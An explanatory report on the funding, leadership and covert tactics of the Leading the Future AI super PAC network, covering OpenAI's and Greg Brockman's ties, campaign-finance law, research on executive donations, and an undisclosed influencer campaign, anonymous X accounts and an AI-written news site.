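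The complaint was unresolved in late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that LTF had by then routed more than $30 million through the Delaware companies. It still describes the violation as an allegation. The FEC keeps complaints confidential while it considers them, so the lack of news is weak evidence about the merits.

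### Build American AI and Nathan Leamer's texts

If OpenAI did give money to the network, Build American AI is the most likely place for it to have gone unnoticed. LTF's reports up to March 2026 list only one gift to the nonprofit, $500,000 on October 9, 2025. NOTUS reported $5 million, but the FEC report and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* both give $500,000.

That is far too little to pay for what the nonprofit has done. In 2025, LTF and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, according to Transformer. LTF can't have paid for much of it, because apart from its transfers to other groups, it spent only about $539,000 that year, on things like lawyers, consultants and a poll. If the campaign cost anything close to $10 million, most of the money came from donors whom Build American AI has not named.

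The best evidence about who the nonprofit's funders are comes from Nathan Leamer, its executive director. On May 3, 2026, he told Transformer in a text message that "four separate entities" funded him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer later asked him how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work. He replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. He added, "They run LTF which funds my crew BAAI."

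OpenAI and LTF both contradicted him in June, when they told Transformer that OpenAI had never funded the nonprofit. OpenAI also denied that the Brockmans had funded it.

Leamer may have been telling the truth. He runs the organization, so he would normally know who pays for it, and "corporate funders" is an odd way to refer to a married couple. The nonprofit's unexplained income could easily include a gift from OpenAI. On the other hand, the denials are specific, and a false one would have been risky because people at OpenAI, LTF and Build American AI would have known about the payment, at a time when OpenAI's own employees were asking hard questions about LTF.

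He may instead have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Greg Brockman. His second message supports this, because he described money going from the funders to LTF and then to his group, and LTF's reports list the Brockmans, but not OpenAI, among its funders. The number four also fits loosely. Citation Needed's page groups the network's donors under four main companies, with totals that match the gifts from Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, Lonsdale and Perplexity. Someone who thought of each donor as a company could arrive at the same list, although Conway's firm, SV Angel, would make it five. However, LTF's disclosed gift covers only a small part of what the nonprofit appears to have spent, which weakens this reading.

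If Leamer did mean Brockman, OpenAI's denial is accurate but incomplete. The Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI directly, but when LTF gave the nonprofit its $500,000, they had supplied half of the money in LTF's account. Their proportional share of that $500,000 was about $250,000.

Leamer may also have been wrong. He said the funders dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, so he may have known only second-hand who they were and assumed, as many people in Washington did, that OpenAI was one of them. He referred to corporate funders on two occasions, which makes a typing error unlikely but is consistent with a mistaken belief.

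The shorthand reading seems most likely, mainly because of Leamer's second message and the two denials, but it isn't certain enough to rule out a company gift. The texts are the only direct testimony that OpenAI paid, and they come from someone with no obvious reason to invent that claim. Leamer could resolve much of the uncertainty by naming the four entities.

Build American AI's tax returns will reveal little about who funds it. The group must tell the Internal Revenue Service each year how much it raised, according to NOTUS. The public version of the return, Form 990, also covers total spending, senior staff pay, the largest contractors and any large grants to other organizations. It normally lists the size of each major gift but not the giver's name. The return could therefore show that four donors supplied most of the income, which would fit Leamer's first text, but not whether OpenAI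 was one of them. With extensions, a nonprofit can also file more than ten months after the end of the tax year.

If another nonprofit had passed money to Build American AI, it would have to list the grant on its own public tax return, though not the source of the money. Companies have no such duty, so if OpenAI had given to Build American AI directly, the public would probably find out only if someone involved disclosed it or an investigation forced them to.

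## "Personal capacity": when an executive's gift counts as the company's

Nobody has traced any of OpenAI's own money to the LTF network, so the dispute is mostly about the Brockmans' $25 million, which OpenAI says they gave in a "personal capacity". That could mean they used their own money, made the decision themselves, or were pursuing their own aims rather than OpenAI's. Under US election law, the main question is whose money it was.

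### Giving in another person's name

Federal law bans contributions that hide the real donor. The FEC's regulation, *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions* (eCFR), forbids people to give in someone else's name, to knowingly lend their own name to such a gift, or to knowingly accept one. Donors break the rule if they pass on money from someone else without telling the recipient who supplied it.

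A common violation is for a company to repay an employee for a political gift. The FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014) warns that this can lead to substantial civil penalties and jail time. It is also illegal for the company to cover the gift with a bonus. But ordinary pay and shares belong to the employee, so Brockman could lawfully give away wealth he had earned at OpenAI, provided the company didn't pay him to do it.

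A company can be liable for political contributions it didn't know it had funded. An employee of the toy company Mattel had hidden the repayments from it, according to the law firm Wiley's *Large FEC Fines for Corporate Contributions in the Name of Another*. The FEC still penalized Mattel because the money had come from the company. Mattel owed $94,000 of the $477,000 in civil penalties, and a former senior vice president and a former consultant owed the other $383,000.

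Most companies can legally give to a super PAC, so if one repaid an executive's gift, the illegal part would be concealing the source of the money. Companies with federal contracts can't give to super PACs, so for them the contribution itself would also be illegal.

### The ban on gifts from federal contractors

The U.S. Code's *Contributions by Government contractors* forbids federal contractors to contribute, "directly or indirectly", to a candidate, party or political committee, or to anyone else for a political purpose. It applies to contracts funded with money appropriated by Congress. The ban starts when negotiations begin or the agency requests proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the contractor finishes the work or the negotiations end, whichever comes later. Contractors also may not promise such contributions, and nobody may knowingly solicit them from a contractor.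 State and local elections are exempt.

The FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) confirms that the ban on political gifts from federal contractors covers gifts to super PACs. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the ban as a way to keep companies from buying government contracts with such gifts. But the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes applying the ban to super PAC gifts, points out that the case did not involve them and that the lower court had expressed "substantial doubt" about limits on them. A contractor could therefore still challenge that part of the ban.

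The regulation in eCFR's *Federal Contractors* lets a contractor's officers, employees and stockholders give from their personal assets despite the ban. The contractor may also set up a PAC funded by its staff. The Brockmans could therefore lawfully give to LTF even if OpenAI couldn't.

OpenAI may well have been a federal contractor at the time. In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI Public Sector LLC an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI for military and office work, with completion estimated for July 2026. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start (Breaking Defense, 2025). The agreement was in force when LTF launched in August 2025 and when the Brockmans gave in September, and probably still was when OpenAI published its statement on June 1, 2026.

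It is less clear that the agreement counts as a contract under the ban. The Pentagon called it an "other transaction agreement" in a notice reproduced by the contracts database HigherGov. Agencies use these agreements to develop prototypes outside many of the ordinary procurement rules, and neither the FEC's regulation nor its 2024 guidance mentions them. But the statute covers "any contract" for services or supplies, and the regulation's list of what "contract" includes may not be complete. The Pentagon also paid from its research budget, which Congress appropriates, and OpenAI called the deal a "contract" when announcing it.

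FEC staff have also read the ban broadly. Wiley's *Corporations Beware! FEC Leaves Small Business in Crosshairs* describes a chain of car repair shops that gave to a super PAC while one of its shops was servicing a government vehicle. The chain didn't know who owned the vehicle, but the FEC's staff and some commissioners thought the ban could apply. The Pentagon agreement probably counts, but this isn't settled.

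The ban on political contributions by federal contractors might apply only to OpenAI Public Sector LLC and not to its parent company. The FEC has treated businesses owned by Indian tribes as separate from the tribes, so a business's federal contracts don't necessarily stop the tribe from giving. *FEC Commissioners Evenly Split on Federal Contractor Question* (2017) describes another case, in which the commissioners split 3–3 on whether the ban on a limited liability company also covered its only owner. OpenAI has also worked with NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. If any of those agencies contracted directly with the parent company, its separation from the subsidiary would matter less.

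No public complaint appears to accuse OpenAI or LTF of breaking the contractor ban. Such a complaint would have little basis without a known gift from OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint is about the network's vendors.

Lehane presented OpenAI's decision not to fund super PACs as a choice. If the ban applied, OpenAI couldn't lawfully have funded LTF anyway, so the absence of a gift is weak evidence of whether it wanted to support the group. The ban would also make OpenAI's denial somewhat more believable, because a secret payment to LTF would have broken two laws.

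The ban also gives contractors' executives a reason to use their own money. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises on political giving, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) that this explains why the public often associates big contractors with large donations. She warned that "even modest coordination" or the use of company resources could lead to a finding that the company itself had made the donation.

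This is a lawyer's cautious advice to companies, not a legal test, but it shows why Lehane's role matters. The kind of general advice he says he gave Brockman is unlikely to turn a personal gift into a company one. The case would be more serious if Global Affairs staff had planned the gift or negotiated its terms during working hours, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

### Brockman's reasons and Schleifer's argument

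A gift can be legally personal and still serve the donor's employer. In February 2026, Brockman discussed his political giving with Max Zeff of WIRED, in an interview quoted by Obsolete. Zeff wrote that, according to Brockman, the donations were "in service of OpenAI's founding mission", which he described as developing highly capable AI and distributing its benefits to all of humanity.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* reports that Brockman also told WIRED he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. He saw himself as an apolitical founder and said that making AI "benefit everyone" was "the most important thing". He was explaining both the gift to LTF and another $25 million that he and his wife gave to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC.

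Brockman's remark about the mission is the strongest evidence of motive because it comes from the donor, although Zeff paraphrased it. It strongly suggests that the gift was connected to OpenAI, but it doesn't contradict the company's statement that Brockman was not acting on its behalf. A doctor at a cancer charity might give her own money to a campaign for more cancer research because she believes in the charity's mission, without the charity having any part in the decision.

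OpenAI's mission also differs, at least in principle, from its business interests. Brockman may sincerely believe that light regulation would help humanity. But it would also help OpenAI, which he co-founded and where he is president, so outsiders can't easily separate his beliefs from his interests, and he may not be able to either.

Companies can benefit from this ambiguity, as Teddy Schleifer argued in a post quoted by Obsolete. A company can claim credit for the gift if it becomes useful, or say that the executive and his wife acted on their own if it becomes embarrassing.

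OpenAI has done the first of these. There is no public record of it doing the second, and its June 1 statement that no outside political group speaks for it would make doing so awkward. But a company may not need to claim credit, because legislators can see who gave the money and where he works, and may treat the company more carefully as a result.

Schleifer's argument is about incentives, so it applies equally to an executive who acted alone. It also leaves out the harm to the company. Personal giving may have let OpenAI deny responsibility, but the company has still faced a boycott, hostile press coverage and an internal dispute over a gift it says it did not control.

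Rank also affects how people interpret personal gifts. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers have given to the opposing side, and critics of LTF don't treat those gifts as OpenAI's. They can reasonably view a president's gift differently, because he has more influence over the company and more reason to consider its interests.

### Research on executives' donations

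Political scientists and economists have long disagreed about why people give to politics. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most people give in order to participate, and give more as they get richer, rather than to buy policy. More recent research has tested whether this is also true of executives, whose companies may gain or lose from political decisions.

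In *Campaign Contributions from Corporate Executives in Lieu of Political Action Committees* (2017), Brian Richter and Timothy Werner tested whether chief executives gave more to candidates for Congress when those candidates refused money from company PACs. They studied candidates who refused PAC money in some elections but accepted it in others, and compared what the same company's chief executive gave the same candidate across those elections. A long-standing relationship between the two therefore couldn't explain any difference.

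Richter and Werner's 2013 draft covers S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2008 and 51 candidates who refused PAC money at least once. When a candidate started refusing it, the average chief executive gave that candidate $3.39 more. The increase was about $65 if the company's PAC had previously supported the candidate. Chief executives' giving did not measurably change at companies without a PAC. The dollar figures in the published version may differ.

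These amounts are small because most chief executives give nothing to most candidates. Including those zeros, the average gift from a chief executive to a candidate was $2.06. The $65 replaced about 12% of what the candidate lost from the average PAC that had previously given. Other executives may have replaced more.

This study is the closest research to the OpenAI case because it shows some executives giving when their company can't. It found no effect at companies without a PAC, and OpenAI has none, but that is only weak evidence for OpenAI's claim. Those companies lost nothing when a candidate refused PAC money, whereas OpenAI may have been unable to fund a super PAC that its president wanted to support. Richter and Werner suggested that companies' government affairs officers might coordinate such giving. Lehane holds a similar job at OpenAI, but that is not evidence that he coordinated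 Brockman's gift.

Edoardo Teso's *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?* (2022) tests whether a company's leaders give more to members of Congress who gain influence over its industry by joining a relevant committee. Teso matched 401,557 directors and executives at 14,807 companies to their donations between 1999 and 2018, and used lobbying records to identify which committees mattered to each industry. His model accounts for lasting political sympathy between a donor and a politician, and for changes in how much each donor gives and each politician raises overall.

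Company leaders were 11% more likely to give to a politician who had joined a relevant committee. The increase was 20% for members of the majority party, who have more control over legislation, and close to zero for members of the minority. If the leaders had just learned that the politician shared their interests, party control shouldn't have mattered so much. The effect also began only when the politician joined the committee.

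Teso estimated that the executives gave about $20 million to gain influence, equal to 53% of what their companies' PACs gave to members of Congress. He considers this a minimum, because politicians can help a company without sitting on a relevant committee. But the $20 million was only 5.8% of what the executives gave to members of relevant committees, and the wish for influence explained 13% of the gap between their giving to those members and to others. Most of the giving had other causes, or causes that his method couldn't detect.

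The effect was larger before the *Citizens United* ruling in 2010. Teso thinks executives had less reason to give strategically once their companies could spend directly. Federal contractors didn't gain that freedom, so their executives may still have more reason to give than other executives do.

**Ideology.** Adam Bonica reached a different conclusion in *Avenues of influence* (2016). He linked 3,736 of the 4,493 directors and chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in July 2012 to donations going back to 1979. He tested whether frequent donors between 2004 and 2012 chose candidates whose politics were close to their own or, like investors seeking access, candidates who held power or were likely to win.

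| Donors | Ideology fits better | Investment fits better | No clear difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors and chief executives | 397 | 27 | 366 |
| Company PACs | 111 | 680 | 402 |
| Other individual donors | 4,223 | 90 | 687 |

Company leaders' donation patterns were much closer to those of other individuals than to those of their companies' PACs. They also rarely backed both sides. In the 2012 presidential election, only 3% of those who supported a nominee gave to both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney.

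The two studies are more compatible than they look, because Bonica compared explanations for a donor's overall pattern of giving, while Teso measured how much that pattern shifted when a politician became more useful. An executive can give mainly to politicians she agrees with and still give a little more to those who can help her company. *Mixing Motives*, a more recent study with data from 1980 to 2024, reports in its abstract that executives devote a larger share of their donations to strategic giving than other donors do, but that a "non-trivial" share expresses their own views.

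Pay seems to be part of the reason. Chief executives are more likely to give if their pay depends more on their company's performance, according to Teso's summary of a 2007 study by Sanford Gordon, Catherine Hafer and Dimitri Landa. Bonica notes that the study explains how much executives give, but not whom they support. The finding would still be a reason to expect founders with large holdings in their companies to be politically active.

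The workplace may influence other employees' political giving too. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (2022) found that executives and ordinary staff gave more to politicians their company's PAC supported, especially powerful ones who mattered to the employer.

### From small gifts to $25 million

These findings may not apply to the Brockmans' gift, because the studies mainly concern gifts to candidates, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars. In Richter and Werner's draft, a chief executive who gave to a candidate gave $1,364 on average. The Brockmans' gift was about 18,000 times larger. Teso explicitly left out donations to outside groups.

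The money also works differently. Teso said in Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* (2020) that executives' small gifts are useful because they "open doors" for a company's lobbyists. A super PAC like LTF instead tries to influence who wins and how legislators vote. A donor might want that to help a company, but might also want it out of conviction.

Bonica's data provide limited evidence about larger gifts. In 2010, company leaders gave 91% of their money to Republicans, largely because of big donations to outside groups trying to win Congress back for the party. That looks more like partisanship than an attempt to stay on good terms with whoever was in power. But LTF supports candidates from both parties on a single issue, so the comparison is loose. *Mixing Motives* treats giving to both parties as a sign of strategy, which would fit LTF better. Still, someone who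 cared deeply about AI policy might support the same candidates.

A more basic difficulty is that no statistical finding can establish why one couple gave. The researchers inferred motives from thousands of donors and from how their giving changed when circumstances did. The Brockmans gave to LTF on one date, and OpenAI has no PAC whose choices can be compared with theirs.

According to the research, executives often give for their own political reasons, so it would be wrong to treat every gift from a company president as the company's. But they also give strategically often enough that a "personal" gift shouldn't be assumed to be unrelated to the company. The purpose of this gift is more informative than the averages. LTF campaigns on the regulation of OpenAI's industry, and Brockman connected his donations to OpenAI's mission, so he probably meant the gift to help OpenAI, at least as he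 understood its purpose. The research can't establish whether OpenAI asked him to make it.

### Anthropic's gifts in its own name

Anthropic, by contrast, gave its $40 million as a company, to Public First's nonprofit arm. According to Sledge, the company stipulated that the money could not go toward elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

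Anthropic can't call the $40 million an executive's private matter. Employees, customers and legislators know whom to hold responsible and can judge whether Anthropic's policies match those of the group it funds. Amodei's gift raises the same question as Brockman's, but the answer matters less because Anthropic has already said publicly which side it supports.

The condition that Anthropic's money not be spent on elections is a limited safeguard, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work and issue advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The condition may also have a legal use. Federal contractors can't make gifts for political purposes, and a ban on election spending would help them show they had complied. OpenAI might have been able to make a similar gift to a nonprofit, even if it couldn't fund a super PAC.

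Tools for Humanity, a company Sam Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. a week before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to the Brennan Center. Federal records list the gift under the company's name, and it is the only one the company has disclosed there.

Giving openly also has risks. Bonica describes how Target faced a national boycott in 2010 after it gave $150,000 to a group supporting a candidate for governor of Minnesota. He also suggests that disagreements among a company's leaders may discourage it from taking sides in elections. Both concerns apply to OpenAI, where some staff strongly oppose LTF. A personal gift spared the company from having to agree on whether to support the group, but it also left employees who objected with no company decision to challenge.

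## Who set up the group, who runs it and who answers for its tactics

OpenAI's critics base their case on people as well as money, and on Chris Lehane more than anyone else. They often fail to distinguish between helping to found a group, deciding what it does and being able to shut it down, though a person can be involved in one of these ways and not the others. There is good evidence that Lehane helped to found LTF, but much less that he or anyone else at OpenAI has directed it since or could shut it down.

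### Lehane's part in the founding

In the earliest account, an article on LTF's creation quoted by Obsolete, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz "were involved in initial conversations earlier in the year" about the need for policies friendly to the industry. Lehane and Brockman both worked at OpenAI. But the three could have discussed policy without designing a super PAC, and it is unclear from the Journal's sentence who suggested one.

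Other accounts give Lehane a larger role.

| Source | Lehane's role in creating LTF |
| --- | --- |
| Wall Street Journal, quoted in Obsolete | Took part in "initial conversations" |
| OpenAI's spokeswoman, quoted in Transformer | "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" |
| Lapowsky | Gave "input" |
| WIRED, quoted in Obsolete | "helped set up" the group |
| Revolving Door Project | Set it up as one of his "first acts at OpenAI" |
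| The Tech Oversight Project | Conceived it; LTF is his "brainchild" |

The first four descriptions could all fit the same events. The fifth has a problem with timing, because the Revolving Door Project itself dates Lehane's arrival as OpenAI's policy chief to August 2024, and the Journal places the talks in 2025. Calling the group Lehane's "brainchild" would require evidence that the idea was his. It could just as easily have come from Andreessen Horowitz, which had already funded a similar cryptocurrency group and whose head of government affairs took part in the talks.

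Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* lists Brockman among the backers who launched the network. He lent it his name and then gave it money, but nobody has reported that he designed it.

According to Transformer, Lehane was among several people who advised on creating the whole network, including the nonprofit Build American AI. But an OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" the nonprofit. If Transformer is right, her statement is true only if Lehane's advice doesn't count as OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI needs the same assumption to reconcile its May and June statements about support for LTF.

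Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead LTF. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this. An opinion article in Common Dreams similarly claims that Lehane "reportedly tapped" the group's leadership, but "reportedly" suggests that the claim came from someone else's reporting. The claim is plausible because Lehane and Vlasto had worked together on Fairshake. But Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors, so it also had reason to know Vlasto and could have recommended him.

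If Lehane did choose Vlasto, he contributed much more than general advice, because LTF says Vlasto is one of the two people who make all its decisions. But that wouldn't prove that Vlasto takes instructions from Lehane.

### The Fairshake model

Fairshake and its affiliates made cryptocurrency the biggest-spending industry in the 2024 general election, according to Transformer's article *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. They attacked or supported candidates on whatever subject was likely to work, which usually wasn't cryptocurrency. The New Yorker described this campaign in a long profile of Lehane in October 2024. One political operative told the magazine that the industry would end the careers of people even slightly critical of it.

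LTF used the same method against Alex Bores. It opposed him because he had sponsored an AI safety law, but Lapowsky reports that its ads accused him of enabling deportations by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) because he had once worked for Palantir. Bores says he left Palantir over its contract with ICE, while Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's backers. Bores told Lapowsky that LTF announced its opposition so early to "scare anyone else from taking action".

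The cryptocurrency campaign also included a nonprofit, Stand With Crypto. Coinbase, an exchange and one of Fairshake's largest donors, created it. The group gave candidates letter grades, organized local chapters and made at least four visits to the Capitol. Because it had members, the industry could talk about the "crypto voter" instead of the demands of a few executives.

Build American AI seems to be copying this. By early March 2026 it had signed up at least 500,000 supporters, mostly through advertisements that cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about a dollar a name. Some of the advertisements said that "Congress must act now", which a reader could easily take as a call for stricter rules. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival nonprofit Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", but the supporters appear to be real people, even if many did little more than fill in a form.

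Lehane often gets the credit for the cryptocurrency strategy. Coinbase's chief operating officer, Emilie Choi, told Lapowsky that he "helped us flip DC on its head". But both of LTF's leaders also had connections to the campaign. Vlasto was Fairshake's main spokesman, and Logan Dobson, a vice president at Zac Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, ran Stand With Crypto, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Moffatt and Vlasto could have brought most of the model to AI without Lehane.

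Lovely gives the wrong date, 2022, for Fairshake, probably because Lehane entered the cryptocurrency industry that year. The Revolving Door Project reports that he left Airbnb to become chief strategy officer of Haun Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal, both place the success that LTF wanted to repeat in the 2024 election.

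Lehane's work for the crypto and AI industries overlapped. Lapowsky reports that Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took charge of its global policy that August, so he was already an OpenAI executive during the election that made Fairshake's reputation.

Lehane also joined Coinbase's board in 2024 and still sits on it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that Lehane effectively created Fairshake "when he was at Coinbase", but the Revolving Door Project lists him as working at Haun Ventures at the time, with a seat on Coinbase's advisory council from 2023. Maio objects in *The Shell Game* that Lehane now has legal duties to Coinbase while he works for a company that benefits from the same political template. The board seat ties him to one of Fairshake's main funders, but it gives him no authority over LTF, and Coinbase is not among LTF's disclosed donors.

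### Who decides what LTF does

LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto "solely" make all decisions about "candidates, policy or operations". That matches Lehane's statement to WIRED that he had tried to "let them be their own independent outside thing".

The staffing of Build American AI supports this. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, used to be vice president of public affairs at Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, and its president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there. Neither appears to have come from OpenAI. Leamer had also worked closely with Targeted Victory when he ran the Digital First Project, which presented itself as a nonprofit but was not a separate legal entity. Transformer traced the project to American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) organization founded by a Targeted Victory vice president, and found that American Resolve had paid the firm about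 $544,000 of the $666,000 it spent in 2022 and 2023.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Lehane "provides informal advice" to LTF, which is the most direct evidence against his account. Lapowsky cited the report in early 2026, months after LTF launched. When she asked OpenAI about LTF, the company referred her to the super PAC, which did not reply. If the report describes the period after the launch, it is hard to reconcile with Lehane's claim that he had given no feedback since August 2025. But it may describe the months before the launch, or Lehane may not count answering an occasional question as feedback. Nobody has published an example of advice he gave after LTF started.

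Leamer's remark that the "corporate funders all have a say" also contradicts the word "solely". But he added that the funders dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, so even on his account the two consultants ran the group. If donors had a say, Andreessen Horowitz probably had the most, because it gave twice as much as the Brockmans. Transformer notes that LTF has often taken positions similar to the firm's. LTF may also have followed the White House. When LTF launched, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that the group's positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser.

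Moffatt and Vlasto probably make LTF's decisions. It is harder to believe that donors have no influence on those decisions, because consultants who depend on a few very large gifts have a strong incentive to learn what the donors want. A donor could influence LTF this way without giving instructions, and there would be little evidence of it.

### Whether Lehane or Brockman could stop it

Michael Page, the former OpenAI lawyer whose post Obsolete quotes, claimed that Leading the Future "wouldn't exist in its current form" without Lehane and that Lehane "could kill" it in that form.

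An AI super PAC would probably have appeared even if Lehane had stayed out. Andreessen Horowitz would still have had its $50 million, its interest in AI policy and its experience with Fairshake. It could also have hired Moffatt and Vlasto, who both had links to the cryptocurrency campaign.

Without Lehane, though, LTF might not have had the Brockmans. They supplied half of its money in 2025, and their names are the main reason people associate the group with OpenAI. Page's first claim is true in an important sense if Lehane's general advice on political spending persuaded Brockman to give. Lehane mattered much less if Brockman had already decided to, or if Andreessen Horowitz recruited him. Neither Lehane nor Brockman has described their conversation in detail. Page's wording also makes the claim easy to satisfy, because almost any adviser who changed the plan would have affected the group's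 "current form".

His second claim is weaker. Lehane has no known office at LTF, and Hunt's statement gives him no part in its decisions. He could try to persuade Brockman, Vlasto or Andreessen Horowitz, or OpenAI could publicly urge candidates to refuse LTF's support. Either step might hurt the group, but only the people who control it could shut it down.

Donors have some power over a group, but mostly before they give. A political contribution is a gift, so a donor who regrets one normally can't demand it back. The donor can still try to influence the group through the prospect of another donation or by embarrassing it with public criticism.

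An unpaid pledge gives a donor more leverage than the possibility of future gifts, because the group may be counting on the money. The Brockmans' second $25 million, which LTF expected by the end of March 2026, would have increased its funds by about half. Reporters exposed the influencer campaign, the anonymous accounts and the AI-written news site between late April and early June, when the pledge was overdue. LTF would have found it difficult to ignore a request from Brockman to stop such tactics at that point, but there is no public record of him making one.

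The pledged money never arrived, but LTF kept spending until the election and still had more than $20 million afterward. This is the closest thing to a test of Page's second claim, and it shows that LTF could survive without new money from OpenAI's president. Page might argue that LTF's "current form" included the Brockmans as continuing donors, and that this form did end. But it ended because of Brockman's decision, and nobody has shown that Lehane made that decision for him.

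Lovely asked whether Lehane and Brockman were "powerless to redirect or stop" LTF. Brockman had some power to do so, at least while he still owed the group $25 million. Lehane's power is less certain, because it would have depended on his relationships with Brockman and Vlasto.

### The influencers, the X accounts and the news site

Several organizations were involved in the network's tactics. Donors gave to Leading the Future (LTF), which Moffatt and Vlasto ran. LTF funded Build American AI, which also had donors it did not name. Outside firms then paid or invented the people the public saw.

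| | Influencer campaign | Anonymous X accounts | AI-written news site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made public | Early May 2026 | Early June 2026 | Late April 2026 |
| Who addressed the public | Creators on TikTok and Instagram | "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" | Unsigned articles and a reporter named "Michael Chen" |
| Outside firm | SM4 | Vendor not named | Vendor not named |
| Closest documented link to the network | The agency said it reported to Vlasto | Build American AI said its vendor was behind the accounts | LTF said one of its vendors had used the site |

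The evidence is strongest for the influencer campaign. Obsolete reports that Taylor Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics, discovered it when someone offered her money to take part. A staff member at SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign for Build American AI, told her the aim was to subtly change the public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) adds that the network sought out "left-of-center" creators and describes the resulting posts as undisclosed advertising.

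Arguing that China is a threat is ordinary politics, and OpenAI does it openly. In January 2026, Lehane published an agenda saying that the United States "must continue to outcompete China". The objection to the influencer campaign is that viewers didn't know someone had paid for the message.

SM4 said it reported directly to Vlasto, one of LTF's two leaders. Build American AI was formally the client, but Vlasto seems to have supervised the work. Neither Obsolete nor Transformer quotes the network admitting anything about this campaign or trying to blame the agency.

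Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, had run a similar campaign before. In 2022, the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired the firm to turn the American public against TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company. In early 2023, Leamer's Digital First Project ran advertisements about the risks of TikTok, according to Transformer. The people running the network therefore didn't need OpenAI to suggest a covert campaign about China.

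The network's clearest admission concerned two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, connected both to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". In another post, it boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling systems of data centers.

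Build American AI then admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts, as Transformer reported. The admission confirmed the link, but not who had approved the posts or what they were for. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* alleges that they were meant to frame activists and call for violence. Framing activists is a plausible motive, since the account impersonated the kind of person LTF's supporters blame for violence. Some posts, like the one about lint, could also have been crude satire. But an honest satirist wouldn't need to hide that the AI industry was paying, and readers who took the account seriously would have been misled about AI's critics.

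The news site, The Wire by Acutus, came to light because it contacted Nathan Calvin, one of the network's opponents. A reporter named Michael Chen emailed him for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any editors or writers. Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

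In the site's code, Johnston found a button for generating a draft, a box for giving the AI background information, and another for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". The editorial review took a median of 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and someone usually published the article about 10 seconds later. The software had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway. At least one expert, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, gave the site comments believing that independent journalists ran it.

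Johnston has very good evidence that AI wrote the articles, but weaker evidence about who paid for them. He connected the site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire, because the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had promoted the articles, appeared in one as a source and represented several of the interests the articles favored. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Moffatt co-founded both Targeted Victory and Leading the Future. From this, Johnston inferred that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site.

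Futurism was right to say that the connections were "not a smoking gun", because each step could have another explanation. Targeted Victory has many clients besides LTF, and Novus may have done other work for it. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, while others favored drug companies, natural gas and Republican Senate candidates, so the site probably served several customers.

LTF then said that it had not known about the site or used it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". The statement confirmed the link that Johnston had inferred, although "used" could mean anything from placing one article to paying for the site. LTF had ended the vendor's contract but did not name the vendor, so outsiders can't tell whether it was Novus or a firm that had hired Novus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that by August the site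 was still online but had published nothing new.

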